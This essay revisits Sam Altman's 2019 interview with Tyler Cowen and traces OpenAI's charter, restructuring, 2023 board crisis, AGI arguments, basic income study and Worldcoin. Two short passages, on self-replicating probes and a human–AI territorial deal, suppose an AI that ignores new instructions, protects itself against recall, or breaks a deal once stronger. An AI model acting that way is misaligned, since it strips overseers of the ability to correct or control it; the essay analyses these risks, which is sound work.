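# Sam Altman's 2019 Interview with Tyler Cowen on AGI, Safety and Talent

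## The 2019 interview and OpenAI at the time

On 28 January 2019 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Altman before a live audience in San Francisco. *Conversations with Tyler*, a podcast from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, released the 68-minute interview on 27 February as episode 61, *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent*. Altman was then president of Y Combinator, a company that invests in new startups and trains their founders. He also helped to lead OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory that was trying to build AI more capable than people and to make it safe. He and Cowen talked mostly about startups, though OpenAI is the main reason to return to the interview now.

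Paul Graham, co-founder of Y Combinator, recalled in *Sam Altman for President* that Altman was one of the founders in the first batch Y Combinator funded, in 2005, and that recruiting him to run it took more than a year. Altman became president in 2014. In November 2018, Y Combinator's notes to *Sam Altman on Choosing Projects, Creating Value, and Finding Purpose* introduced him as president of YC Group and co-chairman of OpenAI. An earlier post by Altman, *YC Changes*, had listed OpenAI among four groups that Y Combinator's research arm was supporting. Another of the four studied basic income. Universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, came up several times in the interview. Altman told Cowen that by January 2019 he was spending most of his time at OpenAI.

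Cowen was an economist who taught at George Mason, blogged at Marginal Revolution, and had recently published *Stubborn Attachments*. Software Engineering Daily's *Tyler Cowen Stubborn Attachments* (2019) introduced the book as a framework for making decisions. The book is largely a defence of sustained economic growth as a moral aim. Altman alluded to it on stage, saying that sustainable growth is almost always a moral good and that he thought Cowen had said something similar.

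Cowen asked the questions for most of the event, moving quickly between subjects. He then opened the floor, warning that he would cut off speeches. The audience asked twelve questions, eight at two microphones and four that Cowen read from an iPad.

By a rough count, AI takes up less than a tenth of the transcript, or under seven minutes if the talk ran at an even pace. Only the first two exchanges under the heading "On AI" are directly about AI. Cowen asked how Altman could tell whether his money and time at OpenAI were well spent, and whether people with devices attached to their bodies might outcompete AI. He then moved on to UBI, immigration and St. Louis, where Altman grew up. One of the twelve audience questions was about AI (what work would matter most for humans once machines think better than they do). The other mentions of AI are passing remarks. For example, when Cowen asked about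 Bay Area housing, Altman said his view of how soon advanced AI would arrive made it hard to think about anything else.

The other nine tenths of the interview covered how to spot founders, whether Y Combinator would fund Spider-Man or the young Napoleon, nuclear energy, cryptocurrency, coworking spaces and what had gone wrong with San Francisco. Cowen's blog announcement, *My Conversation with Sam Altman* (2019), included three excerpts, two on venture capital and one on Napoleon, so he does not seem to have regarded AI as the highlight.

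### OpenAI and its Charter

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its backers included Altman, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman, and VentureBeat's *Y Combinator president Sam Altman steps down to focus on OpenAI* put the funding at $1 billion. In early 2019 OpenAI still had only around 100 people and sold no products. Its 2018 Charter, a public statement of purpose about a page long, opens with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

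AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI's Charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Taken literally, that is a harder test, because such systems must act on their own and beat people rather than match them, and much economically valuable work is manual. Altman used the abbreviation twice on stage without defining it. He also spoke of "true, superhuman artificial intelligence", which sounds closer to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human across nearly all intellectual work.

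Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Neither Altman nor Cowen used these terms in January 2019, but Cowen clearly had something similar in mind when his first question about OpenAI referred to the "odd sort of event" it hoped to prevent.

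OpenAI grouped the Charter's commitments under four headings. On the distribution of benefits, it promised to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the good of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. It also said that its primary fiduciary duty, the duty to put another party's interests first, was to humanity. On cooperation, it promised to work with other research and policy institutions, but said that safety and security concerns would probably lead it to publish less of its research.

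The other two headings, safety and technical leadership, are in some tension. OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate precautions, yet a laboratory that insists on being at the front takes part in that race. To address this, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

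This promise left OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI would presumably judge for itself whether a rival was value-aligned and had a better-than-even chance of success, and it left the specifics to case-by-case agreements. Still, the promise had some contractual force for a time. When OpenAI took on investors in March 2019, it had them and its employees sign agreements that put the Charter ahead of their financial stakes, and it repeated that it would merge with a value-aligned organisation even if payouts fell to zero.

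Euronews (2026) reported that the promise is missing from the principles Altman set out in April 2026. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) said that these newer principles guide its work. The five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. In the adaptability section of *Our principles*, OpenAI reserves the right to change its positions as it learns more and commits to being open about when and why it does so.

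### Six weeks in early 2019

Altman spoke to Cowen just before several announcements that changed his position at both organisations. On 14 February, 17 days after the recording, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt with a page or more of fairly coherent prose. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), Alec Radford and colleagues declined to release the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They worried that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. They released a much smaller version, quoted the Charter's line about publishing less, and said they were not sure the decision was right. By May OpenAI had begun releasing larger versions in stages.

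According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, Altman now thinks the fears were overblown, but he credits the events with leading to OpenAI's later strategy of deploying its systems step by step. The events became public after Cowen interviewed him, two weeks before the podcast came out on 27 February.

On 8 March 2019, Heather Somerville of Reuters reported in *Sam Altman steps down as president of startup program Y Combinator* (2019) that Altman was giving up the presidency to spend more time on AI and would stay on as chairman. The news came from a blog post Y Combinator (2019) published the same day. A later copy of that post lacks the sentence about Altman, but People Matters' *Silicon Valley Accelerator Y Combinator's President Sam Altman to step down* preserves it, saying that he was "transitioning to Chairman" and had handed his operational duties to other partners.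 Altman (2019), a post of 20 May, does not mention the chairmanship. In it, he named Geoff Ralston as the new president and said he himself would continue as an adviser.

On 11 March, exactly six weeks after the recording, OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, with Altman as chief executive. Two weeks after the episode's release, then, Altman was no longer president of the startup programme he had led when it was recorded, and the nonprofit he discussed in it had just created a business.

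### From capped profit to public benefit corporation

Altman had told Cowen that the most important invention of the Industrial Revolution was the joint stock corporation, because it let large groups of people coordinate and aligned the incentives of investors and workers. OpenAI now wanted a limited version of those incentives. In the March announcement, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of its leaders, explained that OpenAI would need to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff, and that no existing legal form allowed it to raise that much while serving its mission. Their solution was a "capped-profit" company, a partnership controlled by the original nonprofit's board.

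Investors and employees held stakes in the partnership, and each agreed in advance on a maximum return. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first round of investors was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million would reach it at $1 billion, in an example TechCrunch gave. Only a minority of OpenAI's board could hold financial stakes at any one time, and members who held them could not vote on payouts or other decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

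The cap had a safety purpose as well as a charitable one. OpenAI later explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it did not want an incentive to capture unlimited value and so risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. In March 2019, Brockman and Sutskever listed several risks among their concerns, including machines pursuing goals "misspecified by their operator" (misalignment), malicious people subverting deployed systems, and an economy that grows without improving human lives.

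Some observers immediately doubted that 100 times was a real limit, since hardly any investment returns that much. OpenAI expected lower multiples for later investors, and Fortune (2019) noted in July 2019, when Microsoft partnered with OpenAI, that Microsoft was not part of the first round. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman described the cap as in "single digits" by 2021, apparently for new investments. The same post cites press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. If that increase applied to the original cap, the cap would pass 200 times within four years.

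The figure later seemed less absurd. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* says that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, a valuation of $300 billion would already have brought the first investors to their cap. This somewhat overstates the case, because each new funding round shrinks the earlier holders' share, so their stakes grow more slowly than the company does, and a valuation is not a payout. But reaching the cap was no longer a remote possibility, and investors had reason to want it removed.

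OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns on 28 October 2025. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a legal duty to advance a stated mission and to consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the stock, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of it is ordinary stock with no cap, so a holder of shares worth $3 billion keeps the full amount. Cowen had recorded a second interview with Altman on 17 October, and Conversations with Tyler (2025) released it on 5 November.

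Whether the nonprofit gained from the exchange depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, argued in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the Foundation now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives, and put its stake at about $130 billion. This is a fair point, because the old terms entitled the nonprofit only to what remained after investors had reached their caps, which might have been nothing for many years. But Brockman and Sutskever had designed the cap for a future in which OpenAI created orders of magnitude more value than it owed its investors and staff, and Altman had growth on that scale in mind when he spoke to Cowen. In that future, the old terms would have sent most of the money to the nonprofit. The new terms would send it about a quarter, plus any gain from a warrant, a right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold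 after 15 years. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion, so the warrant would start to pay at around $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same.

On paper, the Foundation kept control of the company, since it appoints every director and can replace them at any time. But the two boards have nearly the same members. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), produced by campaigners, counts only two of the Foundation's eleven directors who are not also directors of the company. They are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a researcher with a background in AI safety. Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline that OpenAI had agreed with California's attorney general. The report card describes having two such directors as the bare minimum. It is hard to see how the other nine provide an independent check, since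 they would have to overrule their own decisions.

Musk sued to undo the conversion and remove Altman, but a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that Musk had filed too late, as Matt O'Brien reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Because the case was decided on timing, it settles little about whether the conversion was proper. O'Brien gave the company's valuation as $852 billion. The Foundation's holding was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and the Foundation gave about $41 million in grants that year.

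OpenAI remains a private company. It announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. By September Altman was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and had postponed the listing to 2027, as Allie Garfinkle reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). Brockman, now OpenAI's president, told a conference in early November that the company expected to be ready in 2027, according to Niall Kitson in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

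## Altman's case for building AGI and the choices it would force

Altman rejected the premise of Cowen's first question about OpenAI. The aim, he said, was to make a good event happen more than to prevent a bad one. He never set out his reasoning in order, but his remarks in the Conversations with Tyler transcript amount to roughly this argument:

1. Sustainable economic growth is almost always a moral good.
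2. Real, sustainable growth now comes from technology.
3. AGI will generate more growth than all earlier technology put together.
4. So building AGI is the most important thing to work on, provided that it is safe, that people keep their autonomy and a system of governance they like, and that the whole world shares fairly in the benefits.

Altman would not call growth an inherent good, and he said it is bad "in plenty of times". But he traced many of America's current problems to slower growth, and he wanted to get back to a world where most people's lives improve every year. His case therefore rests partly on how growth affects politics, so someone who cares little for money could still accept it.

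The third step can be read in absolute or proportional terms. World output has grown roughly a hundredfold since 1820, so past growth accounts for nearly all of today's output. In absolute terms, one more doubling would add about as much output as all of that growth did, and at 3% a year the world economy would double in about 23 years without AGI. In proportional terms, AGI would have to increase output another hundredfold, which would take over 150 years at 3%. Altman presumably meant something closer to the proportional reading, since the absolute one would hardly make AGI more important than everything else.

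Altman's argument depends heavily on the conditions in its last step. The first is safety, and without it the prospect of enormous growth is no reason to build AGI. Altman named no technical method for making AGI safe, though Cowen did not ask for one, and a live conversation about startups was an odd place to give one.

Altman told Cowen that pessimism is the most expensive mistake an investor can make. That is sound advice for a venture capitalist, who can lose only the money put into a bad startup and might make a hundred times as much on a good one. That reasoning doesn't apply to AGI, where the possible loss has no such limit and falls on people who never chose to invest. Altman acknowledged this possibility in passing when he predicted the biggest technological wave yet "unless the world gets destroyed" very soon.

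### Chess and the limits of merging

Cowen suggested that if AGI arrives, people might keep up by joining with it, pointing out that he already wore glasses and that others wear hearing aids. Altman replied that in chess, for a short time after computers began beating people, a person who picked the best of a computer's suggested moves could beat a computer playing alone. Then the software improved, and the person started to make the team worse.

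The history broadly fits Altman's account. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and in 2005 two amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. Cowen had presented such teams as a model for future work in his book *Average Is Over* (2013), so Altman was contradicting his host, knowingly or not. If the teams still had an edge in 2013, Altman's "short period" lasted about sixteen years, long enough to make up a good part of a person's career.

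Chess is unusually favourable to the machine because it has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, but studies of other work have found similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Adding the AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding people made results worse when the AI was better, as in Altman's account of chess. Teams did relatively well at creating content and badly at making decisions, though only about a tenth of the results concerned creation.

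In a more concrete example from medicine, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual references. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors had not been trained to use GPT-4, so training might narrow the gap, but it isn't clear that they would then improve on GPT-4's own answers.

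These experiments tested people who consult a machine, but Cowen had asked about people with machines attached. Altman's separate argument for that case was that biology limits the size of a brain, while engineers can build a very large computer with very fast links between its chips. A faster connection to the brain would not remove this limit. Altman thought uploading a whole brain to a computer and then adding to it might work for some people, but little of the biology would be left by then.

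The argument is weaker as a prediction about how people will spend their time. Computers have played chess better than every grandmaster for years, but grandmasters still earn a living because audiences like to watch people play. When an audience member asked what work would matter most for humans, Altman suggested love, creativity and how we treat each other, then admitted that he didn't know. He did not want a future in which everyone had to merge with AI or become irrelevant, which he thought would terrify 99% of people. Being worse than a machine at a task also doesn't settle who should choose the task. Altman went on to say that we will build something smarter than us in every way, but that we get to make many decisions about how to build it.

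### Probes and two-way doors

Altman said we get to make some of those decisions only once. His example was the von Neumann probe, a hypothetical spacecraft that travels to another star system, builds copies of itself from local material and sends them onward. He said that after the probes leave Earth, the speed of light means that eventually "you never get to communicate again", so we had better get the design right before they launch.

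The physics is less final than this. A radio signal travels at the speed of light and a probe must travel more slowly, so the signal always gains on it. If engineers send a correction *T* years after launch and the probe moves at a fraction *v* of light speed, the correction arrives *T*/(1 − *v*) years after launch. For a correction sent after one year, the numbers are:

| Probe's speed | Correction arrives | Probe's distance by then | Earth hears back |
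|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 of light speed | 10 years after launch | 9 light years | 19 years after launch |
| 0.99 of light speed | 100 years after launch | 99 light years | 199 years after launch |

A small delay on Earth can become a very long one in space, and a probe that copies itself at every stop could do a great deal in a century. But only the expansion of space would end contact permanently. Light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies more than about 16 billion light years away. Gravity keeps the Milky Way and its nearest neighbours together despite the expansion, so a probe could travel among them for millions of years and a signal could still reach it.

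Altman's point survives the correction because the probe might not obey the signal. A machine designed to ignore new instructions can't be recalled once it can protect itself, whether it is 99 light years away or in a data centre in Iowa. On this view, the irreversible step comes well before any launch and may be much harder to recognise than the launch itself.

Earlier in the evening Altman had told Cowen that most things in life are "two-way doors", meaning that you can go back through them. He was explaining why it is hard to change an organisation that already works, and he said "most", so he did not contradict himself. But the two remarks call for opposite habits. It is usually best to make a reversible decision quickly and learn from the result, but there is little reason to rush one you can't undo. Someone who has spent years rewarding quick decisions may not notice the difference.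 OpenAI's later policy of releasing its systems in stages is an attempt to keep its decisions reversible, and it works only while OpenAI can take back each release.

### Earth and a hundred light years

Altman gave the example of a deal that humanity might decide to make with AI. Humans would get Earth and everything within 100 light years, AI would get the rest of the universe, and people could live as they liked. He offered this as a possibility ("maybe that's OK") and didn't defend it.

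The terms are less one-sided than they sound, at least for humans. A sphere of that radius contains over 10,000 stars, and people have not yet settled in any other star system. The AI would give up very little by leaving the reserve to humans, perhaps one ten-millionth of the stars in this galaxy alone.

The deal would be hard to enforce. People keep agreements they dislike because they fear a court, an army or the loss of future business. Altman had just said that humans "won't be smarter", and an AI that controlled the rest of the universe would also have far more resources. Humans would have the most bargaining power before signing, while they could still switch the AI off or refuse to build it, and the deal would require them to give that power up. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because a party that expects to become much stronger can't credibly promise not to use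 its strength later. Distance would make enforcement even harder, since news of a violation at the border would take a century to reach Earth.

The AI might have no reason to cheat over something so small, but the promise being easy to keep wouldn't give it a motive to keep it, and an AI that wanted every available star would want these too. Several AIs might police one another, but humans would then depend on a balance of power in which they had no part. The remaining option, building an AI that wants to honour the deal, would work, but it requires the technical method that Altman didn't name, and anyone who had it could probably ask for better terms.

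### Who could overrule Altman

Altman was firmer about who should decide. "I do know I should not get to make it by myself," he told the audience, and he suggested that humanity as a whole should decide on its deal with AI. He has continued to say in public that the decision should not be his alone. When Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked him in a 2023 interview why people should trust him, he replied that they shouldn't, that the board could fire him, and that over time the board needed to become democratic and include all of humanity, according to a later article in Analytics India Magazine. He added that he had no super-voting shares, which let a founder outvote other owners, according to Fast Company Middle East.

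The board tested this on 17 November 2023. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which had lost confidence in him. The remaining directors were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as chairman.

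More of their reasons came out in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner testified to a pattern of behaviour rather than a single cause, including Altman's "resistance of board oversight". Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he had been considering his concerns for about a year. Altman denied being dishonest. According to Quartz (2026), he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given him little justification for it.

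The dismissal lasted five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, many of whom had a financial stake in the company, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it, and later testified that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion and described its reasons accurately. It also found that the directors had acted in haste, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the removal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.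 Altman rejoined the board when the review ended. The review is useful evidence, but it was not independent of the outcome, since the board that commissioned it owed its existence to Altman's return. The public has also seen only the summary.

The board had the legal power to fire Altman, but "in practice, it didn't quite work", he said in March 2024 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. He called this a kind of governance failure and admitted that it made it harder to look someone in the eye and say that the board can just fire him. He also recalled moments when he thought the fight would be one of the worst things ever to happen for AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, took this as a confession that Altman was willing to risk such a result to keep power, when he could have backed Murati and a search for an outside successor. That reading goes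 a little too far, because Altman may have believed that his leaving would be worse for safety than his fighting to return.

Even on the most charitable reading, the episode counts against the 2019 commitment. Altman was very hard to remove even without special shares, because staff and investors would not accept anyone else. The old board was also a poor example of collective decision-making, because four people the public had not elected acted in secret and could not explain their actions to their own employees. Neither arrangement gave humanity as a whole a way to take part, and Altman has not built one.

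He has also wanted freedom from some kinds of oversight. In June 2023 he argued against listing OpenAI on the stock market, saying that a company developing superintelligence would probably make decisions that public investors "would view very strangely" (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now*). There is a good case for keeping shareholders away from such decisions, but it is stronger if someone else can block them.

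### Cash for everyone

Fair distribution was the last of Altman's conditions, and in 2019 his main idea for it was universal basic income (UBI). He told Cowen that it would be "transformative to the amount of human potential unlocked in the world" and obviously right as a matter of social justice. Cowen objected that voters who dislike paying immigrants might respond to a UBI by closing the border, which could leave humanity worse off. Altman said he found this objection the most sympathetic, but would accept that tradeoff and push for more high-skill immigration anyway.

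When someone in the audience asked about Finland's basic income experiment, Altman said he thought the Finns had stopped it and that he would have loved some results to discuss. Finland had run the experiment for its planned two years, and published the first results eleven days after he spoke. They showed better wellbeing but no clear effect on employment in the first year.

Altman was by then backing a larger American study through OpenResearch, formerly Y Combinator's research arm. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, which gave 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their household income averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%.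 Payments to the two groups total $39.6 million. Altman gave $14 million and Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey gave $15 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO's basic income recipients spend more on food, rent*.

The results, which Vivalt and colleagues revised in January 2026, were modest. Compared with the control group, recipients:

- earned about $1,800 a year less, leaving out the payments themselves
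- were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market
- worked one to two hours less a week, as did their partners
- spent most of the extra time on leisure

Recipients did not find better jobs, start noticeably more businesses or complete more degrees. They reported greater wellbeing in the first year, but the difference then disappeared. In the third year, the average recipient household had an income of $57,710 including the payments, against $51,570 for the control group, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. OpenResearch also found that recipients came to regard work as more important, though they worked slightly less.

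This is disappointing for anyone who expected cash to unlock much talent, at least within three years. In *On the UBI Paper*, Mowshowitz credited Altman with funding what many considered the best data so far on the subject, and Altman deserves credit for funding a test that his idea could fail. But the study is a poor guide to the world he had in mind. Recipients knew the money would stop, their neighbours didn't get it, and nobody had to pay higher taxes to fund it. The fall in working hours is a drawback mainly because today's economy needs the work. Altman was imagining a future in which AI might "disemploy 80 percent of the world", where the difficult question would be who would fund the payments.

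His answers to that have moved away from plain cash. Clifford's *TiB 157* summarised Altman's earlier proposal to fund a UBI with a tax on land and a wealth tax paid in company shares. TechSpot reported that by 2024 he was wondering about "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of a future model's computing power to use, sell or give away. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and direct dividends to citizens. All of these would give people a claim on AI's output, which makes more sense than taxing wages if wages are about to shrink. But taxes and public funds operate within national borders, and Altman had told Cowen that the benefits should reach the whole world.

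### A coin for every person

In 2019 Altman did not expect countries to introduce a universal basic income soon, but he could imagine a cryptocurrency that gave every person on Earth a coin. If everyone believed in it, he said, the network could redistribute wealth outside the control of any government.

Later that year he co-founded Worldcoin, which launched its token in July 2023 and shortened its name to World in October 2024. To join, a person looks into a metal sphere called the Orb, which photographs their irises and issues a digital proof that they are a unique human. In most countries they can then claim tokens. The scan stops people from signing up twice, which any scheme that pays every person once has to do.

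It is much less clear where the wealth would come from. World limited the supply to 10 billion tokens for the first 15 years and set aside 75% of them for users, which is slightly less than one token each for 8 billion people. When the price spiked in March 2024, a token was worth just under $12, and it would have been worth far less if billions of people had tried to sell. OpenResearch, by comparison, paid its recipients $1,000 a month. A coin can spread wealth widely only if wealthy people keep buying it, and Altman's appeal to network effects doesn't explain why they would.

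Governments have also restricted World. Kenya suspended sign-ups within days of the launch, and in March 2024 Spain's data protection agency ordered the company to stop collecting data there. By the spring of 2025, World had verified about 12 million people, roughly one in every 700 worldwide.

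## How Altman said he finds talent and builds organisations

Altman thought Y Combinator had seen more good and bad founders than any other organisation in history. He said on Conversations with Tyler that its method was to find the most talented people, invest in them and trust them to drift towards good ideas.

The method dates from Y Combinator's founding. In April 2005, Paul Graham and his friends were sorting 227 applications for their first summer programme. They expected to need two piles, promising and unpromising, but soon added a third for "promising people with unpromising ideas" (Graham, 2005).

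In 2019 Altman thought the most important trait in a very successful founder was probably a vision the person feels compelled to make real. He also looked for determination, which Graham called being "relentlessly resourceful", and the ability to communicate, since a founder has to persuade many people to join. He cared more about how fast people were improving than about how good they already were. He valued speed and decisiveness because they are about the only advantages a startup has over a large company.

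Ten years earlier, Altman might have put raw IQ first. By 2019 he thought founders had to be pretty smart but were very rarely the smartest people around. He said most successful founders came from the upper middle class, which he called a sad statement about the world. Investors may be part of the reason, because someone without family money has fewer chances to meet them and can't work unpaid for long.

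In *New*, Ohanian (2012) invited people with no startup idea to apply to Y Combinator and promised to help them come up with one. Altman recalled in *Idea Generation* that, as far as he knew, every company in this track failed. His explanation was that good founders have lots of ideas, so having none is a bad sign. That seems right, but it means that judging founders includes judging whether they have ideas.

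In *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?* (2009), Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg found more direct evidence for the importance of ideas. They followed 50 venture-backed companies from early business plan to stock market listing. The companies rarely changed their line of business but often changed their managers. But all 50 had succeeded, and Y Combinator usually invests earlier, when changing the idea is easier.

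### The ten-minute interview

Cowen asked how Y Combinator could have spotted the singer Aretha Franklin when she was an unknown single teenage mother. Altman replied that it might miss her on paper, before anyone met her. About 25,000 companies applied each year, and the partners met about 2,000 of them for ten minutes each. He wanted to meet every applicant, and believed the error rate would then become "incredibly low".

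Meeting all 25,000 applicants would take about 4,170 hours, compared with about 330 for the 2,000. Ten panels working eight hours a day could finish in 52 working days, which would be tiring but possible. Choosing among so many people would be harder. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 will build a billion-dollar company, and interviewers recognise nine in ten of those founders but wrongly like one in ten of the rest. They would pick out 22 or 23 of the 25 future successes, along with about 2,500 other people. Y Combinator funded about 400 companies in 2019, so it would have to turn away five out of six of the applicants it liked, probably including most of the successes.

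Altman said that, as far as he knew, Y Combinator had never made a big mistake about an applicant it had interviewed in person. This is hard to check, because the expensive mistake for an investor is to reject a future Airbnb. Most of those mistakes go unnoticed, since many rejected founders give up or take a job. Altman also told Cowen that some companies wouldn't exist without Y Combinator. If so, some rejected founders failed because Y Combinator rejected them, so their failure doesn't show that the interviewers were right.

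Being accepted by Y Combinator also helps founders. Altman noted in *How To Invest In Startups* that an investor with a strong brand can make others take a company more seriously just by investing in it. Y Combinator's companies might therefore do better than the ones it rejected even if the partners chose at random. In a fair test, Y Combinator would accept some borderline applicants at random and compare them with similar applicants it rejected, but Altman did not mention such a test.

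There is some evidence that reputation matters more than judgement. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson found in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (2020) that venture firms whose first investments did well kept doing better than others. Much of that early success came from investing in the right place at the right time, which the firms could not repeat, but the success seems to have given them access to better deals. Zvi Mowshowitz likewise argues in *Startup Roundup #3* that venture capitalists do many foolish things and still win if they have good deal flow.

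Research also suggests that job interviews, especially unstructured ones, are limited predictors of performance. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.42 between job performance and structured interviews, where every candidate gets the same questions and scoring. They estimated a correlation of 0.19 for unstructured interviews, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in performance.

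Cowen and Daniel Gross, a former Y Combinator partner, nevertheless recommend unstructured conversation in their book *Talent* (2022). According to *Notes on the book Talent*, they answer that many of the pessimistic studies tested unskilled interviewers filling dull entry-level jobs. The objection is reasonable, and a Y Combinator partner has certainly had more practice. But practice improves judgement only when people find out that they were wrong, and the partners mostly learn what became of the founders they accepted. The book also reports that investors like very positive pitches, though the founders who give them tend to do worse. This is a concern for anyone trying to identify a great communicator in ten minutes. Time's reviewer wrote that relying on individual judgement leaves more room for bias.

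Altman called rate of improvement the most important thing to judge, but conceded that one meeting can't easily show it. He later advised investors to meet a founder several times, and to take notice if the person has visibly improved at each of three meetings in three months.

### Minutes and days

Altman's best-known evidence that speed matters comes from a small program he wrote to measure how quickly founders answered his emails. He told Cowen that the founders of companies worth over $1 billion took minutes on average and the bad founders took days, though he didn't remember the exact data. He had been saying something similar for years. Marbach's *Email Responsiveness* quotes an older post in which Altman called quick replies one of the most striking differences between great and mediocre founders.

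A few very late replies can push a founder's average response time to days even if most replies are quick. For example, someone who answers nine emails in five minutes each and forgets the tenth for ten days has an average of about 24 hours. A median would have been more informative. Altman also didn't say how many founders he compared or how he decided which ones were bad.

If the gap was as large as he remembered, it was probably real, but it has several possible causes. Quick people may build better companies. Founders whose companies are failing may also put off writing to an investor because they dread it. To tell these apart, Altman would have had to look only at emails sent before anyone knew how the companies would turn out.

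Even then, a quick reply would be weak evidence that someone will succeed, since many people answer email quickly and very few build billion-dollar companies. A slow reply might be more useful as a warning. Altman came closer to this version of the claim in 2020, when he said he had almost never made money from founders who were slow to answer important emails.

Cowen helped spread the test by reposting Altman's criteria in Marginal Revolution's *Sam Altman on start-up talent* (2020), and *Talent* repeats the story of the program. Altman praised the book in a blurb, which Cowen posted in Marginal Revolution's *Some blurbs for Talent, with Daniel Gross* (2022). All of this rests on one set of emails that nobody else has seen. Publicity also makes the test easier to game, since any applicant who has heard of it can reply within minutes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* raised a broader worry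 about *Talent*, that selecting for markers of success may favour people who are good at producing those markers.

### Why Y Combinator had no coworking space

Altman estimated that Y Combinator had 16,000 imitators worldwide, and he joked that they all planned to improve on it by adding free coworking space. He thought the decision not to offer coworking space had set Y Combinator apart more than any other. Founders met once a week and otherwise worked on their own.

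Altman compared a coworking space to a band-pass filter, a circuit that lets middle frequencies through and blocks the high and low ones. The best ideas sound bad at first, he said, and four people in their own office can go on believing in one. In a shared room, the neighbours laugh at the idea, and the founders switch to something plausible that will never matter. The neighbours also discourage the worst ideas, but that does little to help an investor. If an investor puts $1 into each of ten startups that work alone, and one returns $100 while the other nine return nothing, the total is $100. If a shared room turned all ten into sensible businesses that each returned $2, the total would be $20.

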